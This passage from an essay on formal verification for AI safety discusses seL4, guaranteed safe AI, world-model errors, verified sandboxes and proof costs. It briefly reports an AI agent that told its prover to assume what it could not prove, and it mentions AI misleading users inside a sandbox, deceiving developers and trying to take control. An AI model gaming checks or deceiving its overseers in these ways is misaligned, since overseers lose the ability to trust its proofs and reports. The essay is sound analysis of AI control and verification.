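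Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as evidence that people can prove a substantial system correct, though only with "gargantuan effort". They therefore expect AI to do most of the proving. Humans don't need to trust that AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They mention one proof checker that is 300 lines of Python.

They also use one of Gödel's theorems to argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a hostile AI may well find that sequence. But a proof does not guarantee that a physical machine will never violate the property, as the cache crash in seL4 showed, because it only excludes violations within the mathematical model it uses.

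Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, make that model an explicit part of the design. What they call guaranteed safe AI has three parts, each with a rough equivalent in seL4:

| Part | Purpose | Example: a machine that makes DNA | Rough equivalent in seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes what would happen as a result of the AI's output | How a sequence of DNA relates to disease | The formal models of C and the processor |
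| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | No sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins | The abstract specification and security properties |
| Verifier | Shows that the output meets the specification, or limits the probability that it does not | A certificate that a sequence's risk is below a set level | The proof assistant |

This plan is less demanding than the earlier one. The AI can remain an unreadable neural network, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of failure instead of a claim that failure is impossible.

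Errors in the world model still reduce the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of no error is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, even if the proof is perfect. This is one reason for the proposal to approve an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

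### Where proof meets the world

Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in 2024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the second proposal, quotes his main objection that proofs will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its onboard software would run as designed. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

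Dickson took the proposals to promise a failure rate of zero, and would have found rough estimates of failure rates more reasonable. His reading is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI that provably never lies or escapes, but less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows limits on probability. The published reply makes this point with the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

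Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He thinks a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a virus may take days to cause symptoms.

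Supporters answer that the world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains. Such a model allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model in which a temperature can take any value below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. If the AI is safe in every case the model allows, it is safe in the real case too.

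seL4 shows both the value of this idea and its difficulty. The kernel's model of cache instructions was an under-approximation, because it left out the possibility that they could fault. A model that allowed faults would have made the proof fail and exposed the missing check. But a proof can't establish that its own model leaves nothing out. The seL4 team were experts describing a processor with a published manual, and they still relied on an assumption about it that proved false.

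People are even harder to over-approximate. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would do this for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows for any reaction to a sentence would be sound, but no sentence would pass verification. A useful model has to exclude some reactions, and each exclusion is an assumption that could be wrong.

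The reply also relies on monitors that compare the world with the model's predictions while the system runs. If the two diverge, a simpler backup takes over. In one design, the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead, to confirm that the backup could still recover. This suits a robot arm, which can stop, but it would not help after a chatbot had given someone instructions for a weapon, because the backup could not retract them.

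The two sides largely agree on what happened with verified software. Dalrymple (also known as Davidad) says in *flexHEG* that a project by the US defence research agency DARPA showed software could be completely free of exploitable bugs "in the software domain". His paper with Skalse and colleagues acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, warns that users may expect things of it that the proofs do not cover. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can extend the proofs to hardware, biology and human behaviour. Supporters see each gap as the next thing to model, while critics expect the gaps to be much harder to close outside the computer. The evidence so far favours the critics, since none of the proofs in the seL4 and CompCert records covers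 even the hardware.

### Verifying the software around a model

Some researchers in formal methods argue for a narrower use of proof. Proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world, so they treat it as one layer of defence among several. Rather than try to prove that an AI is aligned, they would verify the ordinary software around it: the system that confines the model, the channels through which it acts, and infrastructure it might attack, such as remote login programs and power grids.

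In one such scheme, the model may act only by submitting code together with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its overseers. The model need not be transparent or trustworthy, as long as the checker is sound and the specification rules out the harm. This works best for pure functions, which take an input and return a result without affecting anything else. For code that sends messages or moves machinery, the overseers again face the problem of describing the world.

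The software record carries over to this proposal directly, because what would be verified is software. It gives good reason to expect that proved code will hold up and that trouble will come from unproved code at its edges, hardware, and builds that the proofs do not cover. A highly capable AI would look for those weaknesses. Supporters accept this but argue that systems that are harder to attack would at least slow down an AI trying to take control. A speaker at the seL4 Summit (2026) similarly described security in general as making attacks too costly rather than making a system perfect.

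Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors verified tools but does not consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written software at many tasks, which leaves some risk that verified software cannot remove. A verified sandbox also does not prevent harm through permitted channels. For example, a model used to advise people can mislead them without escaping the sandbox.

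### What cheaper proofs change

The main practical objection to formal verification used to be the labor it required. The original seL4 proof took about half a day of work for every line of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to remove that barrier and make formal verification mainstream.

How much this helps depends on how cost grows with size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes from limited data, much of it from seL4, that the effort seems to grow with the square of the amount of code. If 10,000 lines took 20 person-years, a program of n lines would take

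20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

The article takes 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work needed to write Linux, as the limit for a major project. The formula then gives these sizes:

| Speed-up from AI | Largest program within 7,500 person-years |
|---|---|
| None | About 190,000 lines |
| 10 times | About 610,000 lines |
| 100 times | About 1.9 million lines |
| 43,000 times | About 40 million lines, the size of Linux |

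A hundredfold speed-up in verification lets people verify only ten times as much code in the same time. Dividing a program into parts could help more. Heiser calculates that splitting it into k equal modules could in theory cut the effort to 1/k. By the formula, Linux would take 320 million person-years to verify as a single block, but 4,000 separate modules of 10,000 lines would take 80,000, or 800 with a hundredfold speed-up. Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would together be longer than a single one, and some programs, including seL4, do not divide neatly into modules.

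The article's forecast that AI would speed up proofs by 3 to 10 times over the next few years already looks too cautious. At a tenfold speedup, the formula gives about 60 person-years to verify zlib, which has 55,000 lines. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, their own version of zlib. The comparison is inexact because they wrote new code with proof in mind, which is easier than verifying old C, but developers of new software can often do the same.

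Specifications can be wrong even when proofs are easy to produce. The article cites a 2024 study that found ten specification errors in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business. AI can help with specifications, as it did with the pKVM hypervisor, by drafting them and looking for cases where they give strange results, but it cannot settle what people want when they have not decided. Hollander describes specification bugs as obvious once someone finds them but impossible to list in advance. His method is to run huge numbers of simulations that combine unusual conditions at random, and to investigate near misses as well as crashes. He thinks this could correct an AI that had learned a bad shortcut by accident, but not one that was deliberately deceiving its developers.

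Spectre and Meltdown, for example, are processor flaws that stayed hidden for about 20 years, even though engineers often formally verify security. Writing proofs faster would not have exposed them, because every proof would have made the same mistaken assumption about the hardware.

Specifications may need to be even more complete when an AI writes the proofs. An engineer who follows the design rules for bridges normally wants the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. An AI under pressure to produce a proof may find similar loopholes in a specification without any ill intent. Philipp's agent took a similar shortcut when it told the prover to assume what it could not prove.

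The seL4 team found many mistakes in their specifications while working on the first proof, and engineers at Amazon found that verification made them think more clearly about their designs. If AI agents do the proving instead, people will learn less about the mistakes in their specifications, unless the agents report every change they made to make the proof succeed and someone reads the reports.

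The most useful proofs for an AI developer may be modest ones. Current methods can readily prove, for example, that every request passes through a model's safety filters, because this property concerns ordinary software and needs only a short specification. Attempting such a proof would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters only if the person who wrote the specification had included the contractors' service.
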